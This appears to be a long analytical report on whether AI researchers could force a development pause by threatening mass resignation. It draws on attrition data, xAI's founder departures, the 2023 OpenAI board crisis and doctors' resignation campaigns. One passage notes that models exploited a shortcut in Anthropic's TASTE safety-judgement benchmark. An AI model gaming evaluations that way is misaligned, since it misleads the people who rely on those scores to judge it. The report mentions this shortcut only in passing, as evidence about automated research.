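The two columns rank DeepMind differently, partly because hires per leaver falls whenever a company hires less, even if no more employees want to leave. SignalFire's rates also cover all employees, not only researchers, and they predate Meta's campaign. SignalFire (2026) gives an attrition rate of about 9% for engineers at large technology companies, but no new retention rates for AI developers.

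These rates give managers a baseline for judging the letter. If a third of OpenAI's recruits leave within two years, about 18% leave each year. Without any letter, the company would lose 54 of the three hundred in a year at that rate, or 27 at the 9% rate, and those departures don't count toward L.

Whether researchers would leave also depends on where they could go. Fortune (2025), citing SignalFire's data, reported that engineers in 2025 were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Signatories at OpenAI or DeepMind could therefore carry out their threat by moving to a company with a more cautious reputation, without feeling that they had joined a worse one, but Anthropic's staff have no such obvious place to go.

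But caution may not be why most people join Anthropic. Five current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left because of cash offers from rivals, low morale, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Researchers who leave because their company is behind are unlikely to sign a letter asking it to pause.

The growth figures suggest the industry could absorb a large group, given time. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. A company that starts with a thousand researchers and engineers and doubles in a year adds more than eighty a month on average. Three hundred newcomers would equal less than four months of its normal growth, and several companies could each hire some of them.

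### Contracts, visas and shares

California law voids nearly all agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign and join a rival immediately, provided she takes no trade secrets. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain have less freedom. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had bound some of them to long notice periods and to non-compete terms of up to a year, during which it kept paying them. They lose little money, but a year is a long time to be away from such a fast-moving field. An H-1B visa ties a foreign worker in the United States to a sponsoring employer, and if she resigns she generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. A star will easily find a sponsor, but a less well-known signatory may be competing for one with dozens of colleagues who resigned on the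 same day. Companies also usually grant shares in instalments, and a researcher who leaves forfeits any that have not yet vested, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Curi mentions that elite researchers get favourable vesting schedules. A rival can often replace the shares they forfeit with its own, but a university or a safety charity usually can't.

We can roughly estimate p by guessing how hard it would be for each of the three hundred to leave. Suppose thirty are well known enough to have an offer within days, and each has a 0.8 chance of leaving after a refusal. Another 170 could find a comparable job within a few months but would give up shares and a team they like, so their chance might be 0.4. The last hundred have a visa or a contract that makes quitting risky, so their chance is perhaps 0.2. On average, about 112 would leave, a little over a third.

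If a rival publicly promised every signatory a job, with visa sponsorship and replacement shares, the 0.4 might rise to 0.6 and the 0.2 to 0.5, in which case about 176 would leave. It is not obvious that any rival would promise this. Meta wanted people who would help it build models faster, but these three hundred have just pledged in writing to quit an employer that won't pause.

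## What a laboratory loses when researchers leave

On the rough estimates above, 112 to 176 of the three hundred would resign if their employer refused to pause. The company would lose their work, and perhaps some of the work of colleagues who relied on them. The effect on colleagues is hard to measure from ordinary resignations, because people often leave teams that are already doing badly. Economists have therefore studied researchers who were lost to their teams for reasons unrelated to how their work was going.

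### Sudden deaths and dismissals

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) tracked the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It covered 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor, with the coauthors all at American medical schools, and compared them with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The drop was largest among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. Coauthors of stars with good connections to research funders did no worse than the rest, so coauthors seem to have lost the star's ideas more than the star's influence.

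Most researchers are not stars, and *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) studies ordinary inventors. It uses American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It compares them with people who had shared patents with surviving inventors of the same age and record. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%. Those who had worked closely with the inventor who died lost the most. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to the loss of team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only with a particular collaborator and take several projects to build.

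Inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the dead colleague produced slightly more patents after the death, possibly because they had a better chance of being promoted and getting the firm's resources.

Deaths remove researchers one at a time, so the closest event to a mass resignation in this literature is the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities, which began in 1933. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at every German university from 1925 to 1938. An early version found that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists who had worked in the same department as the people dismissed, but had not coauthored with them, published as much as before.

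The departments still did worse because they no longer had the dismissed scientists' own work. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of scientific staff lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and output stayed down in the long run. Losing 10% of buildings and facilities lowered it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect wore off.

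### How far the studies apply to an AI company

The finding that the loss is concentrated among close collaborators probably does apply to AI laboratories. If one researcher quits and her employer has other people who can do her job, the company may lose little. But the result for coworkers doesn't show what happens when hundreds leave. As Jaravel and colleagues point out, coworkers may depend heavily on one another and still show no harm from a single death, because the firm can replace one person. A company that has to replace three hundred researchers in the same month must compete for scarce people with every other developer.

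Scientists in a university department work on many separate problems, so one scientist's departure needn't delay the others. At a frontier AI developer, much of the staff contributes to a single model. If none of the remaining researchers can fix a fault in the training software, everyone working on that model may have to wait.

An inventor who resigns, unlike one who dies, can take his knowledge to a competitor, and a group that resigns together can take its team-specific capital as well. Among inventors who had patented together in 2002, Jaravel and colleagues found that 30.4% of a member's other patents from 1997 to 2007 also named at least one teammate. The figure was 21.6% for patents that belonged to a different organisation, usually a different employer. A rival that hires five close colleagues therefore probably gains more than it would by hiring five equally talented strangers.

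As a rough estimate, suppose the company has a thousand researchers who contribute equally, all three hundred signatories leave, and replacing them takes a year. The company loses 30% of a year's work, or 3.6 months. If the other seven hundred also become 15% less productive, the loss rises to about 4.9 months. Even without counting any gain to rivals, that is not far from the six months we assumed earlier. But 15% is an eight-year figure for people who lost a direct collaborator, so it is probably too high to apply to everyone in the first year. On the other hand, assuming equal contributions makes the estimate too low if the signatories include the people who run the largest projects.

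### xAI after its founders left

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023 with eleven researchers, and by the end of March 2026 all eleven had left. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026) gives dates and roles for several of them. Kyle Kosic, who ran infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Igor Babuschkin, the chief architect of xAI's chatbot Grok, left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm focused on AI safety. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, and Yuhuai Wu announced their departures within two days of each other in February 2026. Wu had been responsible for the company's foundation models, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Manuel Kroiss, one of the last two to leave, had led pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model, according to The Next Web's *All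 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

xAI reportedly paused its Macrohard project when the project's leader, Toby Pohlen, left within weeks of his appointment, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Macrohard was an attempt to build an agent that could do any office job. About a dozen senior engineers had also recently left xAI. Musk was hiring again, and he and a colleague were reviewing applications that xAI had previously rejected.

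The main models were still released, but late. In November 2025 Musk promised Grok 5 for the first quarter of 2026. By June it had not appeared, and Grok 4, then almost a year old, scored below models from more than ten competitors, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. Grok 4.5 came out in July, and Musk conceded that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better", as Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide* reported. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, when SiliconANGLE published *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Grok 5 had still not been released when Grok 4.7 came out in late September.

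xAI was in trouble before most of the departures, so they don't explain all of this. Grok had 3.4% of the world's chatbot traffic in January 2026, against 64.5% for ChatGPT, and Musk had already postponed Grok 5 several times. Some of the founders may have left because the company was behind. Musk's rocket company SpaceX also bought xAI in early February, and The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) names the restructuring that followed as the main apparent reason for the latest exits.

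Managers also wanted some of the staff to leave. Musk ordered a round of layoffs in mid-March and told employees that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* describes another layoff, of around 60 people who had worked on Grok's image and video tool. L should not include people the employer was about to dismiss.

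### Why new releases are weak evidence

OpenAI and Google have also lost well-known researchers without any obvious collapse. OpenAI lost researchers to Meta in summer 2025 but still led Epoch AI's index in May 2026. Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left Google in August 2026. That November, Google's new Gemini 4 Neon scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Both companies are much larger than xAI, so they lost a smaller share of their senior people.

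Neon's release doesn't show that the researchers who left didn't matter, because models take a long time to make. Dean had been gone for only about three months when Neon came out, so Google probably made many of the decisions behind it while he was still there. Jaravel and colleagues saw the same delay in patents. A co-inventor's rate of invention may drop on the day his partner dies, but his patent count falls gradually because applications already under way keep arriving. The decline was most gradual in fields where inventions take longest.

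Outsiders also can't see what model the company would have released if nobody had left. The economists could compare bereaved inventors with thousands of similar ones, but nobody can compare xAI with a version of itself whose founders stayed. In a field that moves this quickly, a company can improve its models every month and still fall behind its competitors.

Some of xAI's later releases also depended on expensive replacements. Adnkronos' *Elon Musk* reported that Grok 4.5 was the first model to come from xAI's work with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. SpaceX then bought Cursor in August for $60 billion. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays an account of the meeting at which Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were his way of catching up. SpaceX got a product and its customers as well as engineers, so $60 billion is far more than the price of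 replacing eleven founders. But if a company keeps releasing models by paying for new people, that payment is part of what the departures cost it.

Counting releases can also mislead because the company chooses what to call a new model. Musk said in June that SpaceX would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. Three versions of Grok had appeared by late September, but not at that monthly rate, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

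### Which staff the company can least afford to lose

Jaravel and colleagues found that an inventor lost more when the partner who died had been a high earner, and found no significant loss when the partner had earned much less than the survivor. At an AI company, the most damaging departures would probably be those of the few people who run large training runs. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of NVIDIA chips, and a mistake on that scale wastes a lot of money and time. Much of what these people know, such as which warning signs they can ignore, may not be written down. If ten of them sign the letter, managers may worry more about those ten than about the other 290 signers.

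A laboratory loses less when a team that makes a separate product leaves. If the 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool had resigned together, they might not have delayed the next language model at all.

Some safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, and others argue inside the company for caution. If they leave, the company loses a check on its own decisions, but it can keep training models, possibly with fewer interruptions. Managers who saw the safety team mainly as an obstacle would consider its resignation a small loss or even a gain, much as Hirschman's monopolists were glad to lose their most demanding customers. OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024 and kept releasing models.

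Researchers have more leverage if the company can't proceed without them. For example, if it has promised customers or a regulator that its own staff will test a model before release, and the testers leave, it must find new ones, break the promise or wait. Anthropic's delay of late 2026 is somewhat similar, because its length depends partly on progress in safety work. Safety researchers who quit during such a delay might prolong it, but only if managers keep tying its length to that progress and don't decide that a smaller team has done enough.

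The letter needs signatures from the people who build the models because they have the most leverage, but many of them took the job because they wanted to build. If only the safety team signs, the threat may be entirely credible (p is high) and still fail because the laboratory would lose almost nothing (L is close to zero).

### People and computing power

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so the scarcer computing power is, the less a company loses when some researchers leave. If 300 of 1,000 researchers quit, each of the remaining 700 can use about 43% more computing power, and they can run the best of the leavers' experiments. This may be one reason why the coworkers in the patent study did slightly better after a colleague died.

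Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a simple formula:

progress = people^a × computing power^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much progress depends on people, from 0 (extra researchers do nothing) to 1 (extra computers do nothing). The table shows the effect of losing 30% of the researchers for a year with the number of computers unchanged.

| a | Progress compared with normal | Months lost in a year |
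|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 3.6 |

The true value of a for an AI company is unknown, at least to outsiders. In Waldinger's data, losing staff hurt four times as much as losing the same share of buildings. If that ratio held for AI companies, a would be 0.8. This is doubtful, because a chemist in the 1930s could work in a borrowed laboratory, while training a frontier model takes far more computing power than borrowed laptops can provide.

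xAI's experience does suggest that computing power isn't enough by itself. The company reportedly had room for more than 200,000 chips at its Memphis site and was still behind. SpaceX's AI business took in about $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and much of that came from selling computing capacity to others. A company that was desperately short of computers would probably have kept them. Musk drew the opposite lesson, at least in public, and predicted in September that SpaceX's speed at bringing computers online could put it in the lead within about six months.

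### If AI does the research

The blog Astral Codex Ten argued in late 2026 that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and "nearly irreplaceable", so a company would want to negotiate if even a dozen of the best threatened to walk out. It also warned that AI could start making them obsolete as soon as the following year, and urged them to organise before then. Jimmy Ba made a similar prediction when he left xAI in February 2026, saying that loops in which AI systems improve themselves could "likely go live" within twelve months. Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

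If they are right, L shrinks every month, because the company can hand more of the leavers' work to its models. Managers who expect this have a reason to stall, since resignations that would shorten their lead by nine months today might shorten it by three next year. A threat might even push them to automate faster.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is some evidence that this has begun, but it covers only tasks where someone has already decided what to do and how to tell whether it worked. Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill, and AI may be worse at it. Anthropic has a benchmark called TASTE that measures models' judgement about safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that once testers remove a shortcut that models can exploit, newer models score lower than older ones, and some of OpenAI's do worse than chance. This is weak evidence because, as he notes,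 the right answers in such a test are partly a matter of opinion, so low scores may reflect a different research philosophy from that of the people who wrote it.

While AI does the routine work and people still choose the research direction, automation could make a few researchers harder to replace. Suppose two hundred of the thousand decide what to try and check the results, while the other eight hundred run experiments. If AI takes over the experiments, the eight hundred lose nearly all their leverage. But if fifty of the two hundred then resign, the company loses a quarter of the people on whom everything else depends. Before automation, fifty resignations would have removed only a twentieth of its researchers. A threat would need fewer signatures, but they would have to come from senior people who have large shareholdings and probably helped make the decisions they were objecting to.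 Their leverage would last only until AI could choose the direction as well.

Automation may also change how willing researchers are to quit. A researcher who expects to be obsolete in a year gives up only a year's salary by leaving, which makes her threat more credible. But if she thinks automation will make her company enormously valuable, she has more reason to stay until her shares vest.

The loss also depends on what the pause covers. A company that has stopped training but still uses its best models internally can have them do some of the work of researchers who resign. If the pause also stops internal use, the company has to rely on its people again, and they become harder to replace than they were before the pause.

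## The OpenAI staff threat of November 2023

xAI's founders left one or two at a time over nearly two years. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had to consider losing almost its whole staff in a week. The employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and within five days of the firing they had won. Much of the evidence about what each side believed emerged only later, through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whose account of that week was right.

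### From the firing to Altman's return

OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit whose directors were supposed to put its public mission ahead of investors' profits. Four directors voted Altman out: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Toner later said in an interview that they could no longer believe what Altman told them, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. The board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, for example. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, drawing heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as Field (2026) describes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

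The directors told almost nobody beforehand because they thought Altman would find a way to stop them, so they could not find out how the staff would react. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board, concluded that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever said in a deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

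On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from his board seat. Brockman resigned, as did three senior researchers. Hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for Altman's return, and many posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, which invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI, were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

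OpenAI's executives spent the weekend urging the directors to resign. The staff letter later accused the board of replying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something like this.

On Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, instead of taking Altman back. Murati described Shear to Altman in a text message as "rando twitch guy". When Altman asked in the same exchange whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, she replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues".

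The letter began circulating on Monday. Its signers said they might leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported an early count of nearly 500 signatures from a staff of just over 700. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but none of the later accounts disputes that nearly everyone signed.

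Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to fire Altman. He testified in 2026 that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. The other three directors held out through Monday.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became its chair. But the staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman did not return to the board until the following March. Altman also had to accept the outside review. In a message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, he said the company had not lost a single employee.

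### Whether the staff expected to move

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. This is unusually direct evidence that an outside option can change an employer's estimate of p, the chance that the staff will carry out their threat. However, Toner had some reason to stress Microsoft's part, since it makes the board's defeat look less like the result of its own poor planning.

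Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit en masse. He wanted to keep them from starting a separate company or going to other recruiters. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the cash and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and offered the same to staff on American visas.

Microsoft estimated that hiring the OpenAI group could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That is about $32 million for each of 770 people, presumably because Microsoft would have had to replace their OpenAI shares. Microsoft was probably serious about paying such a large sum, since it had worked out the figure within days. But it had also signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, so it may have hoped never to need its new subsidiary.

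Many of the employees hoped the same. Business Insider later reported that the threat had been largely a bluff, that most of the staff had no real interest in working for Microsoft, and that many had felt pressured to sign. According to Best of AI's summary of that report, typical share packages were worth $2 million over four years, and some employees doubted that Microsoft would match them.

But people who don't want to move may still go if everyone else does. An employee who turned Microsoft down after seven hundred colleagues had accepted would have been left at a nearly empty company, without most of the people who knew how to train its models. So even if most of the signers were bluffing on Monday, they could have followed through by Friday once enough of their colleagues had started to leave.

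Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, signed the letter for a different reason. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her testimony that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her signature counted as a threat to go to Microsoft, although she had signed to keep people from going there. She left OpenAI in 2024, believing that it was abandoning its commitment to safety.

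### Pressure, money and missing information

Toner said so many employees signed partly because they had heard early on that either Altman would come back at once with a board he had picked or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, in which investors would buy their shares, and others loved their team or their work. She also said that people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return in case he won.

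Taylor replied that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That is true, but it doesn't answer Toner, who was explaining how the figure got so high. Her explanation is also open to doubt, because 97% of the staff wanted her gone, and a director in that position would naturally prefer to think that many of them were frightened.

The share sale complicates the earlier argument that shares discourage people from quitting. The employees' best hope of selling their shares was for the threat to succeed, so signing the letter protected their money. Signing a letter that demanded a pause would usually put their money at risk, since a pause might lower the value of their shares even if the company agreed to it.

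The staff also had powerful help. Fortune (2023) reported, without naming its source, that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the petition, and the firms that had invested in OpenAI stood to lose most of their stakes if the company collapsed. Altman discussed with Murati when to send it. The petition was hardly a spontaneous protest by researchers against their managers, although 97% of employees probably would not have signed it if they had disliked Altman.

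Many of the signers probably knew less than they thought. Toner testified that Murati, the first to sign, seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor in the firing. The board had acted in secret and explained itself in one vague sentence, so it couldn't expect staff to weigh its reasons. But the signers also had little time to ask for those reasons, since the letter gathered 747 names in a day.

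### Why the board gave way

By the earlier formula, managers should concede when p × L is greater than C. Suppose that losing almost all its staff would have set OpenAI back two years against its rivals (L), if it survived at all, and that the directors put the chance of this (p) at only one in ten. The expected loss would be 2.4 months. Reinstating Altman would have lost the company no lead (C), so if it cared about its position, it should have agreed even if it thought the letter was mostly bluff. If the same staff had instead demanded a six-month pause, C would have been six months and the threat would have failed, because it would have needed a p above one quarter to succeed.

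The concession was also quick to make and easy to check. The board could rehire Altman in an evening, and every employee could see on the next working day whether he was back. A pause, by contrast, takes months to carry out, and only a few people can tell whether the company is keeping to it.

These directors, however, did not mainly care about OpenAI's lead. If Murati described them correctly, they were prepared to see everyone quit. A director who thinks that destroying the company would serve its mission attaches little or no value to L, so no number of signatures should change that director's mind.

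If the staff had scattered, OpenAI's work might have slowed or stopped. Microsoft's offer meant they could instead carry on much the same work together at a company that answered to its shareholders, where the nonprofit would have no say. According to OODA Loop, Microsoft already had a lasting licence to OpenAI's source code and trained models, except for any future artificial general intelligence. Nadella told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data to continue on its own. The prospect of the work moving to Microsoft probably helped persuade a safety-minded board to give in. Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission fits this reading.

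Most of the directors lost the power to oversee Altman, which was a significant loss by their own standards because they had fired him partly for resisting oversight. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had rejected some candidates for the new board and approved others. He said he had proposed mostly business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem. Taylor answered that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

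### What the case means for a pause

Nobody asked OpenAI to slow down. WilmerHale found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and the signers complained that the firing had "jeopardized all of this work". When Altman returned, the first priority he announced was to advance the research plan and invest further in safety. If the board had refused, moving to Microsoft would have caused some delay, perhaps months, while seven hundred people changed employers and set up their systems again. But the delay would have been a side effect, and everyone involved was trying to keep it short.

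This is very different from the letter of the three hundred. Microsoft was willing to consider spending $25 billion because it would get the researchers' work in return. Staff who want development itself to slow down would have to threaten to stop that work, and no rival has a reason to pay them for stopping. A wealthy charity could in principle pay people not to build models, but on Microsoft's figures it would need an enormous fund to match Microsoft's promise.

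The executives and investors who helped the 2023 letter succeed would probably oppose a demand for a pause. They wanted Altman back, so an employee who signed was agreeing with her managers, and by Monday it may have taken more courage not to sign. An employee who signs a demand for a pause may be opposing her managers, her company's investors and many of her colleagues, so the 97% who signed in 2023 is a poor guide to how many would sign.

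In one respect, the case is better evidence of how a pause could fail. Suppose that OpenAI's board had halted the training of its next model that Friday instead of firing Altman, and that Microsoft had offered to let everyone continue the work in a new subsidiary. Researchers who wanted to keep building could have written much the same letter, demanding that the board resume training. Even a researcher as worried about safety as Campbell might have signed it. The directors would have had the same reason to give in, since refusing would have moved the work out of their control without stopping it.

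Those who put more hope in staff pressure can reply that the case settles two doubts about mass-resignation threats. First, it shows that hundreds of well-paid specialists with different views and a lot to lose can act together in time to matter. At OpenAI they did so in a single day, with no union or earlier agreement. Second, it shows that a board with the legal power to ignore its staff may be unable to do so in practice. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority when they fired Altman, yet their decision lasted less than a week. Even if half of the signers were bluffing, the board faced losing more than 370 people, nearly half the company.

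This reply seems right but incomplete. Directors at every frontier developer now know what happened to Toner and her colleagues, and they are unlikely to assume, as Sutskever did, that employees won't feel strongly. But the speed of the staff's response would be harder to repeat. OpenAI's staff named two people in their demand and asked the board to undo something it had done three days earlier, so they didn't have to negotiate over what to ask for. Researchers who wanted to force a pause would first have to agree on which training run should stop, for how long, and what would justify restarting it. If their company had already announced a pause, the announcement would answer most of those questions, and staff could demand that managers restore the pause if they cancelled it.

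## Mass resignations by doctors and nurses

Doctors' and nurses' unions have usually spent months collecting letters of resignation that all take effect on the same future date, whereas OpenAI's staff gathered their signatures in a day. Szabó (2020), in *Professionals on the road to contention*, calls this union tactic a resignation campaign and thinks it is the closest thing in labour disputes to Hirschman's idea of a loyal member threatening to leave.

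Hospital staff have practical reasons to resign instead of striking. Many countries restrict hospital strikes or require emergency cover during them. Resignations fall outside strike law, and the government then has to find other staff. A strike in a public service does little damage to the state's budget, because the government keeps collecting taxes and stops paying the strikers. The pressure on a government therefore comes more from voters than from financial losses, since patients notice as soon as a hospital cancels their operations.

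### Three threats that won close to the deadline

In October 2007 Tehy, a Finnish union of nurses and other health workers, demanded a 24% pay rise over two and a half years. Oneindia's *Finnish nurses threaten mass resignations over pay* (2007) reported that 12,800 of the union's 124,000 members would quit on 19 November if the municipal employers refused. *Precautions taken in view of the looming industrial action in health care* (2007), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, reported that the union aimed the resignations mainly at intensive care, childbirth, emergency care and acute cancer treatment.

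The prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, said there would be no extra money. On 16 November parliament passed a law letting the authorities order nurses to work even after they had resigned, as Eurofound's *Controversy over law restricting right to strike in healthcare sector* (2008) describes. Two days later a mediation board reached a deal. EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal* reports that it gave rises of 22% to 28% over four years, to Tehy's members only. The union got roughly the percentage it had asked for, but more slowly, at 5% to 6% a year instead of 9%.

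The Czech doctors' union began its campaign, "Thank you, we're leaving", in March 2010. It wanted salaries of 1.5 to 3 times the national average, and asked hospital doctors to be ready to resign by the end of the year and work abroad. By February 2011, 3,837 had given notice effective 1 March, according to BBC News' *Czech doctors go for broke*. Eurofound's *Hospital doctors' resignation campaign* (2011) reported that the health minister, Leoš Heger, said doctors "will not simply leave, and if so, they will come back", and that a government adviser expected a few hundred at most to emigrate.

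Heger nevertheless signed an agreement about two weeks before the deadline. It gave doctors 5,000 to 8,000 crowns more a month and promised that by 2013 they would earn the salaries they had demanded, according to Radio Prague. WageIndicator's *Czech Republic* (2011) put the immediate rise at about 11% to 16% of their gross pay.

Slovak doctors copied the tactic within months. More than 2,000 of the country's 6,500 hospital doctors gave signed resignation notices to their union, which held them to submit together, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Nearly one-third of Slovak hospital doctors signed resignation notices* (2011). The notices took effect on 1 December 2011. The union wanted the government to pay each doctor €700 more a month and to stop turning public hospitals into joint-stock companies. The government offered €300, and about 400 doctors withdrew their notices.

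The Washington Times (2011) reported that on 28 November the government declared a state of emergency at 15 hospitals, where doctors who left would face fines or prison. More than 1,200 resignations still took effect. The Czech Republic sent about 30 army doctors, and hospitals in Poland and Austria prepared to take Slovak patients. The two sides reached a deal on 3 December, and EUobserver reported that the government had promised a 40% pay rise. Before Christmas, parliament approved a staged pay rise and halted the hospital conversions, according to *Slovakian doctors promise further action to secure affordable healthcare* (Feinmann, 2012).

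### Eighteen months in South Korea

In February 2024 South Korea's government proposed admitting 2,000 more medical students a year, on top of the existing total of about 3,000, to ease a shortage of doctors. Trainee doctors replied that the government should first improve pay and working conditions. From 20 February about 12,350 of the country's 13,531 trainees walked out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Is a breakthrough finally in sight in Korea's longest ever doctors' strike?* (2025).

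The government ordered the doctors back to work and threatened to revoke their medical licences. The Korea Times (2025) reported that only 1,171 were at work a year later. The threat was hard to believe because the government wanted more doctors, and revoking the licences of twelve thousand would have made the shortage worse.

The government then retreated in stages. In July 2024 it dropped its plan to suspend licences, and it cut the first year's increase to about 1,500 places. In March 2025, after parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, the government offered to abandon the expansion he had started. Few trainees responded. Large numbers began returning only on 1 September 2025, under a new president, after hospitals had spent 18 months postponing procedures, according to The Japan Times (2025).

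| Case | Share who gave notice or left | Time between notice and leaving | When the dispute ended | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2007 | 10% of the union's members | 5 weeks | The day before the deadline | 22–28% more pay over four years |
| Czech Republic, 2010–11 | About 24% of state-hospital doctors | About 10 weeks for most | Two weeks before the deadline | 11–16% more pay, with more promised |
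| Slovakia, 2011 | About 30% of hospital doctors | 2 months | Two days after the deadline | 40% more pay promised, hospital conversions halted |
| South Korea, 2024–25 | 91% of trainee doctors | Under a month | 18 months after the walkout | Expansion dropped, at least for a time |

### Why some governments settled sooner

Where the signatories worked mattered more to the outcome than how many signed. Finnish nurses won with a tenth of their union, while nine in ten Korean trainees were out for a year and a half. The Slovak doctors who resigned included seven in ten of the country's surgeons and anaesthetists, as Feinmann notes, and a hospital without an anaesthetist can't do most operations.

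But immediate harm can't be the whole explanation either, because Korean hospitals ran short of staff at once. A clearer difference is that the three European governments could each make a deal with a union that could call off the resignations. One agreement with Tehy cancelled more than 12,000 of them. The Czech union agreed to start withdrawing its members' notices three days after signing, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Czech health care crisis over, doctors promised EUR80mil*. Slovakia's union had its doctors return as a group four days after the deal. Schelling observed that some threats work only if they come with a promise, and these unions could promise that thousands of people would stay.

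South Korea's government made some of its concessions without getting any such promise. It dropped its plan to suspend licences even for trainees who did not go back, as ABC News reported in *South Korea will withdraw plan to suspend licenses of striking doctors*. The government was also trying to undo a walkout, which is harder than preventing one. In January 2025, hospitals advertised places to 9,220 residents and only 199 applied.

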